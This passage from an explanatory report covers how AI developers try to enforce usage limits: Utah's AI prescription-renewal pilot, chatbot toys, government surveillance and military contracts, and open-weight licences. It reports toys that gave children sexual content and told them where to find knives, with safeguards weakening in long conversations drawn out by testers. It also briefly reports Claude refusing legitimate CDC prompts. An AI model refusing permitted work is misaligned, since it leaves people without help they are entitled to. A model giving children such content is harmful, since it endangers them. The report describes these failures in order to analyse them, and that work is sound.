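1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 22%.

Reviewing the next 1,000 as well raises the chance to about 71%. After that, a 10% sample would include, on average, only one in ten errors. Utah has tightened the first stage since the agreement. To advance, Doctronic must now reach 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines, rather than 250 across all the drugs, and the office must still approve the move. This makes it less likely that a safe record with common drugs will hide problems with less common ones.

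### Objections from doctors

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board also said refills are not routine, because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, check for side effects and ask whether the drug still works.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. This answered the immediate safety worry, but not the board's objection to what would follow once doctors stopped approving each renewal. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) raised the same objection in May, warning that human review would become "episodic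 rather than continuous". In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. The office has since set up a working group with the board.

The position under federal law is also unsettled. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah. If the FDA did intervene, Utah's agreements would not protect the companies.

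In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026), a Stanford professor on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a system after people have accepted it and faces less scrutiny than at the start. Mello has reason to expect pressure for expansion. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its first list for safety and hopes to add some later. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the State of Utah asked for help with about 40 new proposals. The software can enforce whatever list it is given, but officials have to decide how long that list should become. Under the Doctronic agreement, the office's director can amend the company's plan in writing after consulting the licensing division.

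## Chatbot models in children's toys

A toymaker can build a talking teddy bear without training an AI model. It puts a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection in the bear, which sends the child's words to a model on another company's computers and plays the answer aloud. This makes the toymaker a downstream developer. The company that trained the model often bars young children from using its own chatbot.

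Older talking toys could say only a limited set of things. Mattel's Hello Barbie, sold from 2015, answered a child with one of thousands of lines that writers had prepared, so it could not discuss a subject they had left out. A toy built on a chatbot model composes a new answer each time, so it stays suitable for children only if the model's training, the toymaker's instructions and any filters all work. The market is already large. China had more than 1,500 registered AI toy companies by October 2025, according to *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys*, and one seller, Miko, claims sales of more than 700,000 units.

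### What the terms allow

OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over. When the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG) asked about toys in 2025, OpenAI confirmed that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. It also referred PIRG to its usage policies, which require companies that build on its models to "keep minors safe".

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. They forbid using the models to show minors "age-inappropriate content", which includes graphic sex, violence and self-harm, but do not prohibit products for children. OpenAI's *Business terms* add that customers may not "send us any personal information of children under 13" or let minors use the services without a parent's consent. A three-year-old may well tell a toy her name, so the toy's maker could easily break the rule on personal information.

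If OpenAI's ban on users under 13 covers a child talking to a toy, every toy for small children that runs on an OpenAI model breaks it. But OpenAI told Ars Technica that businesses aiming such products at children must follow privacy law and obtain parental consent (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). That requirement makes sense only if the company permits the products. In practice, OpenAI seems to treat the toymaker as its user, not the child.

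Other companies set different limits. Most of the terms below come from NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewrite of an NBC News report from March 2026.

| Company | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Rule for children's products that others build |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Allowed, with safeguards and parental consent |
| Google | 13 | Forbidden if the product is aimed at under-18s or likely to reach them |
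| Anthropic | 18 | Allowed, if the builder adds safeguards and tells users the product runs on AI |
| xAI | 13 | The business terms do not repeat the age limit |

A children's toy that runs on Google's Gemini breaks Google's terms even if it works safely. The same toy running on an OpenAI model breaks OpenAI's usage policies only if something goes wrong, such as the toy talking to a child about sex. Anthropic's terms also allow the toy, with conditions. A parent in a shop usually can't tell which company's rules apply, because the box may not name the model.

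Until October 2022, OpenAI required downstream developers to submit their applications for review and wait for approval before launch, according to its policy changelog. The next month, it stopped requiring them to register applications at all and said it would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. This ended approval by use and left only detection after release. The November 2026 policies bring back prior approval for companies that give others direct access to OpenAI's models, but they exempt companies that only build a model into their own products. Most toymakers would fall under the exemption.

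### PIRG's tests in 2025

For Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, PIRG bought four toys and could fully test three of them. (The fourth, Robot MINI, would not stay connected to the internet.)

- Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket from Curio, is sold for ages 3 to 12. Curio's privacy terms list OpenAI and Perplexity, another AI company, among the firms that may receive a child's information.
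- Miko 3, a $199 wheeled robot, is sold for ages 5 to 10. PIRG could not establish which model it used.
- Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy, came with no stated age range. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though its owner could choose a different model.

In short conversations, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex, drugs and violence, or to send the user to an adult. Kumma performed worst, telling the testers where they might find knives, pills and matches. In conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, Kumma running on GPT-4o discussed sexual practices in explicit detail and introduced sexual topics that the testers had not raised. It gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match when the testers switched it to a model from the French company Mistral.

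OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Miko 3 avoided this problem almost by accident. It retained little or nothing from one question to the next, which made it a duller companion but also a safer one, because a tester could not lead it gradually towards a forbidden subject.

The testers were adults trying to make the toys fail. PIRG thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way, and it warned that the toys' answers changed from one try to the next. The tests therefore show that a bear on sale could hold these conversations, but not how often children had them. Common Sense Media, a group that rates media for families, later assessed a wider set of answers. Its January 2026 assessment found more than a quarter of AI toy responses unsuitable for children, according to *Child advocacy groups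 urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026).

### The suspension of FoloToy

Before the report came out, OpenAI told PIRG that it gives downstream developers some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. PIRG could not find out whether toymakers had to use the tools. Within days of publication, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys. By mid-December, Kumma was back on sale, and PIRG found that it no longer explained matches or sexual kinks.

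OpenAI hosted the model and could have seen the traffic, but the suspension came after a consumer group bought a bear and tested it. Private testers had found StarLink corn in much the same way. But the remedy was far quicker than a grain recall, because closing one account can cut off every bear that depends on it.

OpenAI's action also had limited reach, because Kumma's owners could already switch to other companies' models. One of those models had explained how to light a match, and OpenAI had no control over it. Cutting off a toy also hurts the families who own it. Harding recalls that the $800 Moxie robot stopped working when its maker went out of business, and parents had to explain the loss to their children.

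A second toy showed that OpenAI may not know whom to suspend. In December 2025 PIRG reported that the Smart AI Bunny from Alilo, a Chinese company that makes products for children up to six, had also discussed sexual topics. Alilo advertised the bunny as running on GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no activity from Alilo's internet domain, and was investigating. The advertising may have been false, or a supplier may have held the account, in which case the requests would have reached OpenAI under another name.

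### Signing up to build a bear

After studying the toys, PIRG studied the companies that supply their AI models. R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich published this second study in March 2026 as *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*. They counted what toymakers advertised and tried to become toymakers themselves.

PIRG found more than 20 toys for sale online whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models and five whose sellers claimed to use Google's. A few claimed to use Anthropic's or xAI's. If the claims are true, the five Google toys break Google's terms, while using OpenAI's models in a toy does not by itself break OpenAI's usage policies. But some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products, and some claimed to use both OpenAI's and Google's models in the same toy. Because the figures count sellers' claims, the number of toys that run on each company's models could be higher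 or lower.

PIRG applied for developer access at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Only Anthropic asked what PIRG planned to build and whether the product was for minors. The other four asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted little more than an email address and a credit card, according to Landymore in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. PIRG then used OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's platforms to build chatbots that acted as a teddy bear for children, and each took less than 15 minutes.

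So Anthropic's question did not keep the bear off its platform. NBC News also found that Anthropic requires organisations to accept extra guidelines about products for minors, but did not show these guidelines to someone who signed up as an individual.

A dishonest toymaker could get past a better sign-up question with one false answer. An honest one would at least learn the rule, whereas many StarLink growers never learned theirs, and the AI company would have a list of children's products to test. Cross told Landymore that she would want such a list if she ran an AI company. A false answer would also give the company a simple reason to close the account, without having to prove that the toy had harmed anyone. Asking the question takes almost no effort, so it is odd that four of the five companies didn't ask it.

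### Which model is in the bear?

By the time of the March study, FoloToy was advertising access to GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model than the one Kumma used when PIRG first tested it. When PIRG asked about this, OpenAI replied that FoloToy's access was still revoked.

Both statements could be true. Landymore lists several possibilities. FoloToy may have made a false claim, or opened a new account under another name. It may also have been running one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which need no account, though the GPT-5.1 label would then be wrong. A company could also use somebody else's account. OpenAI forbids its business customers to buy, sell or transfer the keys that give software access to its models, but a key generally works for whoever holds it. The approval that OpenAI now requires of access intermediaries could make this harder, if OpenAI can find the intermediaries.

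OpenAI was better placed than any outsider to investigate, but it gave PIRG no explanation beyond its denial. A parent or regulator talking to the bear could not easily tell which model was answering. A suspension that outsiders cannot check does little to deter other toymakers and gives parents little reason to trust the suspended toymaker.

### Who should keep the toy safe

In reply to the March study, OpenAI said that its rules apply to every downstream developer, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs automated classifiers to help keep its services from harming minors. An Anthropic spokesperson said that downstream developers must use age-appropriate safeguards and follow the company's usage policy. Google and xAI did not respond to NBC News.

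The companies argue for leaving most of the work to the toymaker because the toymaker knows its product. OpenAI made this argument in March 2026, when it published ready-made safety policies for protecting teenagers and wrote that downstream developers "are best positioned to understand the risks" of their own products. This is true of the audience, since a toymaker knows that it is selling to four-year-olds and the model's developer may not. But the toymaker did not train the model and may know little about how its safeguards behave after 40 minutes of conversation. Cross objected that companies which have released no child-safe version of their own chatbots were leaving the job to "unvetted third parties".

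Moving the job back to the model's developer might not be enough either. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with its own safeguards. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* that Common Sense Media found most of them failed. That product is for older children, and OpenAI controls every part of it.

*AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) describes mixed results from the tests of seven toys that PIRG ran for its 2026 report. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, so a toymaker under pressure can improve its product a good deal. Alilo's bunny failed for the second year in a row, although the company had promised a rigorous review after the first failure. A $120 panda from GoLabs also gave sexually explicit answers, along with a ten-point list of places to look for knives.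 Seven toys is a small part of the market, since campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site alone.

### Pressure on shops and lawmakers

OpenAI revised its rules on minors in October 2026 but still did not require toymakers to seek approval. On November 23, 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to obey the law, and eBay said it keeps its policies under review. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's did move to withdraw two of the toys PIRG had tested, according to the toynews-online.biz blog post *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026).

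Two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission in March 2026 to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were marketing unsuitable AI toys deceptively (Office of Senator Duckworth's *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026)). Mattel has partnered with OpenAI but has said that their first products will be for older customers and families. The states have been more active, with nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026), a paper from a technology policy think tank, opposes blanket bans because they would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. PIRG also sees possible benefits, such as in language lessons, from systems designed for teaching but not from a general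 chatbot inside a toy.

California has gone further than the AI companies. The same blog reports that from January 1 the state will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16. An inspector could enforce this rule without knowing which model a toy runs on or who holds the account, avoiding the difficulty PIRG had with FoloToy and Alilo. The inspector would still have to decide whether a toy is for children under 16. Many of the Amazon listings that campaigners examined promoted toys for children as young as three but gave the age range as 16 to 18.

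## Surveillance and military limits in contracts with governments

An AI company can close a toymaker's account for breaking its terms, but a government is harder to hold to a limit because it can keep its work secret, change the law and punish a supplier that refuses. In 2025, Microsoft cut off part of its service to an Israeli intelligence unit after learning from a newspaper that the unit had apparently broken Microsoft's terms. In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its terms for the US military, and the military stopped buying from it.

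### Microsoft and the archive of phone calls

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rents out storage, computing power and AI tools such as translation. Israel's Ministry of Defense buys these on Microsoft's standard terms, which forbid customers from using the services for mass surveillance of civilians.

SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products* recounts a February 2025 Associated Press investigation that drew on internal Microsoft data. The AP found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The military was using Azure to compile phone calls and text messages from mass surveillance, and it checked the results against its own AI systems for choosing air strike targets. Several Azure subscriptions were linked to Unit 8200, which collects signals intelligence.

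Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

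On August 6 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 had used Microsoft products to help build a system that collected, translated and analysed millions of Palestinian civilians' phone calls a day, and that Microsoft's European data centres held the data. The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021. Nine days after the article, Microsoft opened a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it.

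On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith also thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

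### Why Microsoft did not find the breach itself

In the second review, investigators read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but never opened the ministry's files. Records like these can show that a customer rents a lot of storage in the Netherlands and buys a lot of translation, but not what the files contain, because an archive of intercepted calls may produce the same bill as an archive of training videos.

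Microsoft had good reason not to open the files. A cloud company that read a customer's data whenever a newspaper accused that customer of wrongdoing would scare off hospitals and banks as well as armies. But because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, it could not confirm a breach of its surveillance rule without outside help.

Microsoft could have become suspicious sooner. The Associated Press had used Microsoft's own data six months before The Guardian's article, and the evidence that persuaded Microsoft in September came from its business records. But Microsoft had examined documents in May and found nothing wrong. It called The Guardian's allegations "additional and precise", so the investigators may have needed someone to tell them which unit and data centre to look at.

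Some Microsoft employees may have known more about military projects than headquarters did. In June 2026, Microsoft announced changes that include closer oversight of staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Someone with such a clearance may learn what a military project is for but be legally barred from telling the company. JNS, a news agency that covers Israel, described a reported internal inquiry into whether Microsoft's Israeli office had met the company's transparency requirements, and said several managers in its government division had reportedly left.

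### What the cut-off left in place

The ministry kept most of its services. SecurityWeek reported that the Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them. An Israeli security official said the cut-off would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had a motive to play down the effect, but Hossam Nasr, a protest organiser whose campaign wanted Microsoft to end the contracts, also thought it was small. He said the company had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit". Human Rights Watch (2025) called the cut-off an important first step and asked Microsoft to review all its business with the Israeli authorities.

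The ministry could also move its data elsewhere. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* acknowledges press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Microsoft could stop the ministry from using its computers, but it had no way to make the ministry delete the recordings or to set terms for the next supplier. FoloToy's customers could similarly switch the bear to another company's model.

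Covington's factual findings did not change between September 2025 and the end of the inquiry, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) dates to June 4, 2026. Microsoft promised stricter review before it signs national security contracts, periodic checks on how its policies apply as a customer's work changes, and more guidance for employees. It has also given employees an anonymous way to report misuse. These measures should help Microsoft notice a suspicious project earlier, but none involves looking at what a customer stores. The Decoder pointed out that nobody at Microsoft had ever examined the contents of the military data.

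Microsoft once used a tighter control. In the weeks after October 7, 2023, the Israeli government asked for emergency help finding hostages, and Microsoft reviewed each request, approving some and refusing others. The government had to state a purpose before it got help, whereas a customer with an ordinary subscription agrees to the terms once and then uses the service without asking for approval each time.

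### Anthropic's two limits

In Anthropic's case, the customer objected to the limits themselves. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the department more freedom than it gave its commercial customers, allowing it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The company always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could kill without a human deciding that it should.

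In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained by email that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he said Anthropic believed that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

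Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered in January 2026 that all its contracts for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept it. If Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits, which would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

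Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed in early March.

### Two laws and two rulings

The department designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts reviewed the decision.

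| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |
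| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei. It warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The department did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't do this. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't read the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. It can change Claude's behaviour only by training a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract wording, saying "we are very close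 here", on March 4, after the designation.

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a limited financial harm to one company against judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in the September opinion Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He answered the point about delivered models by saying that the department would need new versions, each of which Anthropic shapes through training. In dissent, Judge Henderson read the law as aimed at deception and subversion, and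 thought it did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

Together, the rulings make it risky for a developer to enforce limits on how the government uses its model. Lin found that the military usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Anthropic therefore posed no threat to military operations, but the department could also have broken the limit without Anthropic knowing. Training Claude to refuse the forbidden work would make the limit stronger, but the D.C. Circuit has held that the government may exclude a supplier because it fears the supplier will do this.

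Training a model to refuse can also hinder a government's legitimate work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. No lasting dispute followed, though a military commander would be less patient with such refusals.

### The position in late 2026

Lin's ruling set aside the first designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal, as it did in April after she temporarily blocked the measures. The second designation stays in force, so the department can keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

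On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

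Meanwhile, the department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude, set in March, passed at the start of September. On September 10 Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported that the department had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. A month later Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, a large supplier of military software, said that Claude had "already been replaced" and that operations were not affected (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). A victory in court would let Anthropic compete for the work again but would not oblige the department to buy Claude or accept the two limits.

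The government never broke completely with Anthropic. During the litigation, agencies were discussing Anthropic's newer Mythos model with the company, and according to press reports in Lin's record, the National Security Agency was starting to deploy it. The export controls the government placed on Anthropic's models in June were a separate measure.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump's order, when the military had barely started to remove Claude. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that helps them find and choose targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence,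 ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By November 26 the Pentagon had not released its own findings.

Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. His answer fits what Lin found about how much Anthropic can see of military use. Anthropic supplied the model, Palantir built it into a larger system, and officers used that system on classified networks. Claude might have summarised the intelligence on the school, or been used for something else that day.

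Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That could well be right, since software that works perfectly will still pick the wrong building if its records are years out of date. But Palantir has an interest in the claim, and outsiders can't check it while the Pentagon withholds its findings.

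Even a full account might not reveal a breach of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but Claude's help in choosing a target was probably allowed if a human approved the strike. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at once, so we can't infer how long anyone spent on a single target, but the pace shows how much depends on what counts as a human decision. An officer who accepts a recommendation after a glance complies with the wording of the limit, even though most of the selection was automated.

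Asking about military use had also counted against Anthropic. After the January 3 US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor, identified in media reports as Palantir, about Claude's part in it. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection, and Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Michael nonetheless cited the question in his memo as a reason to distrust the company, and the D.C. Circuit included it among the department's grounds. A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its product has to ask, and other suppliers will have noticed that Anthropic's question was held against it.

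### Should a company limit a government's lawful uses?

The government's supporters appeal first to accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit, which it summarises in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. The brief argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

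Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a commander in the middle of an operation would depend on the company answering that call. A military that bought from ten suppliers could also face ten different lists of forbidden uses.

Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He claimed only that Anthropic may decide what it sells and that it knows better than its customers where its product fails. Smith had similarly said that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. If a seller states a limit before the parties sign a contract, the buyer is free to go elsewhere, and Lin noted that nobody disputed the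 department's freedom to do so.

Anthropic's case for its contract limits seems stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. It has tested Claude more than anyone else, so it is well placed to judge whether the model can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, though the answer may change as models improve. Whether the government should be free to assemble lawful data on millions of Americans is mainly a question about what the law should be, which Congress and the courts normally settle. Anthropic replies that they have not yet settled it for AI. That is a fair worry, but it leaves a private company setting rules that voters did not choose.

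Accountability to voters is a weaker argument in the Israeli case. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in Israel's national elections, so the people whose calls Unit 8200 recorded had no say over the government recording them. A supplier's terms were one of the few limits on the surveillance that did not depend on that government.

### Can anyone hold a government buyer to a limit?

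To enforce a limit, a supplier must learn of a breach, be able to stop it, and survive the customer's reaction. Microsoft learned of the breach only with The Guardian's help, but it could stop the services that ran on its own computers. It also had less to fear from its customer's reaction, because Israel's defence ministry has no power over an American company comparable to Hegseth's. Anthropic could neither see how the department used its model nor stop that use, and its customer could order much of the government to stop dealing with it.

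Competition further weakens suppliers' bargaining position. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department as "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just won the business. Henderson warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking being officially labelled a security threat. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument in its petition.

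A supplier has some leverage over a government that already depends on it, since the department needed more than six months to move its classified work away from Claude. But if Anthropic had used that leverage by threatening to withdraw Claude during a war, it would have proved the government's point that relying on the company was dangerous. Anthropic instead offered to help with the transition.

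Hegseth's clause leaves the law as the only limit on use in the department's AI contracts. Courts can stop unlawful surveillance and Congress can forbid a type of weapon, but both first have to learn what the military is doing. In the Minab case, the public was still waiting for the Pentagon's account nine months after the war began.

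## Open-weight models and licences that restrict use

After publishing an open-weight model, a developer has no more control over the copies than Anthropic has over the models it delivered to the Defense Department. The developer therefore has to put any restrictions on use in the licence.

### How a restriction travels with the weights

The developer lists the forbidden uses in the licence and requires anyone who shares the model to pass on the terms. If somebody breaks the terms, the developer can sue.

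Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires users to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which is part of the agreement. Anyone who distributes Llama 4, or a product that contains it, must also supply a copy of the agreement and display the words "Built with Llama". If a user breaches any term, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. Disputes go to the California courts.

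Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users promise not to use the model, "or allow others to use" it, for a long list of purposes, including military work, espionage, malware, the operation of critical infrastructure, and the unlicensed practice of medicine or law. They also may not remove the model's safety measures. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations.

The Llama 4 terms also limit who may use the model and where. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission from Meta. People and companies based in the European Union get no rights to Llama 4 models that handle more than one type of data, such as images and text, though they may use finished products that contain them. Meta can check compliance with these limits more easily than compliance with its limits on use.

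Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, are a family of ready-made licences with similar restrictions. BigScience, the research project behind the language model BLOOM, wrote one of the best known. Anyone who redistributes a model released under it may choose a different licence, but must include the original restrictions on use "as an enforceable provision". One restriction forbids using the model to defame or harass people. Anyone who shares StarCoder, a code-writing model developed by BigCode, must give recipients a copy of its licence, but may replace the licence's restrictions with similar ones that serve the same purpose.

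*Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of BigScience's wording, points out that the clause requires people to make the restrictions enforceable but does not require anyone to enforce them. It is also unclear who could enforce them. If a small company modifies the model and sells it to a customer who uses it for harassment, the company may be the only party with a contract to sue on, and it has little reason to spend money suing its own customer.

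### How many models carry use clauses

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models. More than a million had no licence, and almost 650,000 had one. About 12.1% of the licensed models, or nearly 79,000, had a licence with clauses restricting use, while 61.5% had a standard open-source licence that allows any use.

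Restrictions are more common among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models as of January 2026 and found a use policy for 21.2%. That figure excludes the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which made up another 19.2%. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licences nor the models' documentation refers to it, so a company could download Qwen and never learn that the policy exists.

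McDuff and colleagues also ran a free website that builds custom licences from 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones. Users created 308 licences in 14 months. They often chose clauses against disinformation and seldom chose those about injury or death, perhaps because it is harder to imagine a text generator causing a death.

McDuff and his co-author Danish Contractor, who helped to develop this kind of licence, concluded that tools for tracking whether people obey the clauses are "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find licensed code in a software project, but they are poor at detecting what the project does with it. The same copy of StarCoder could help to write a spelling game or a surveillance tool. A large company may have staff to check how its models are used, but a university group usually does not. Even a developer who can trace a model to a product has few ways to establish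 that the product breaks the terms.

They suggest better methods of tracing models and their outputs, and public forums where people can report violations. They also expect some developers to give up on tracking and try to make the model itself perform badly in forbidden areas, so that the restrictions don't depend on users keeping a promise.

### How the terms get lost

A licence can restrict a law-abiding company only if the company sees it. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have studied how often a model's licence terms stay with it when programmers build it into software.

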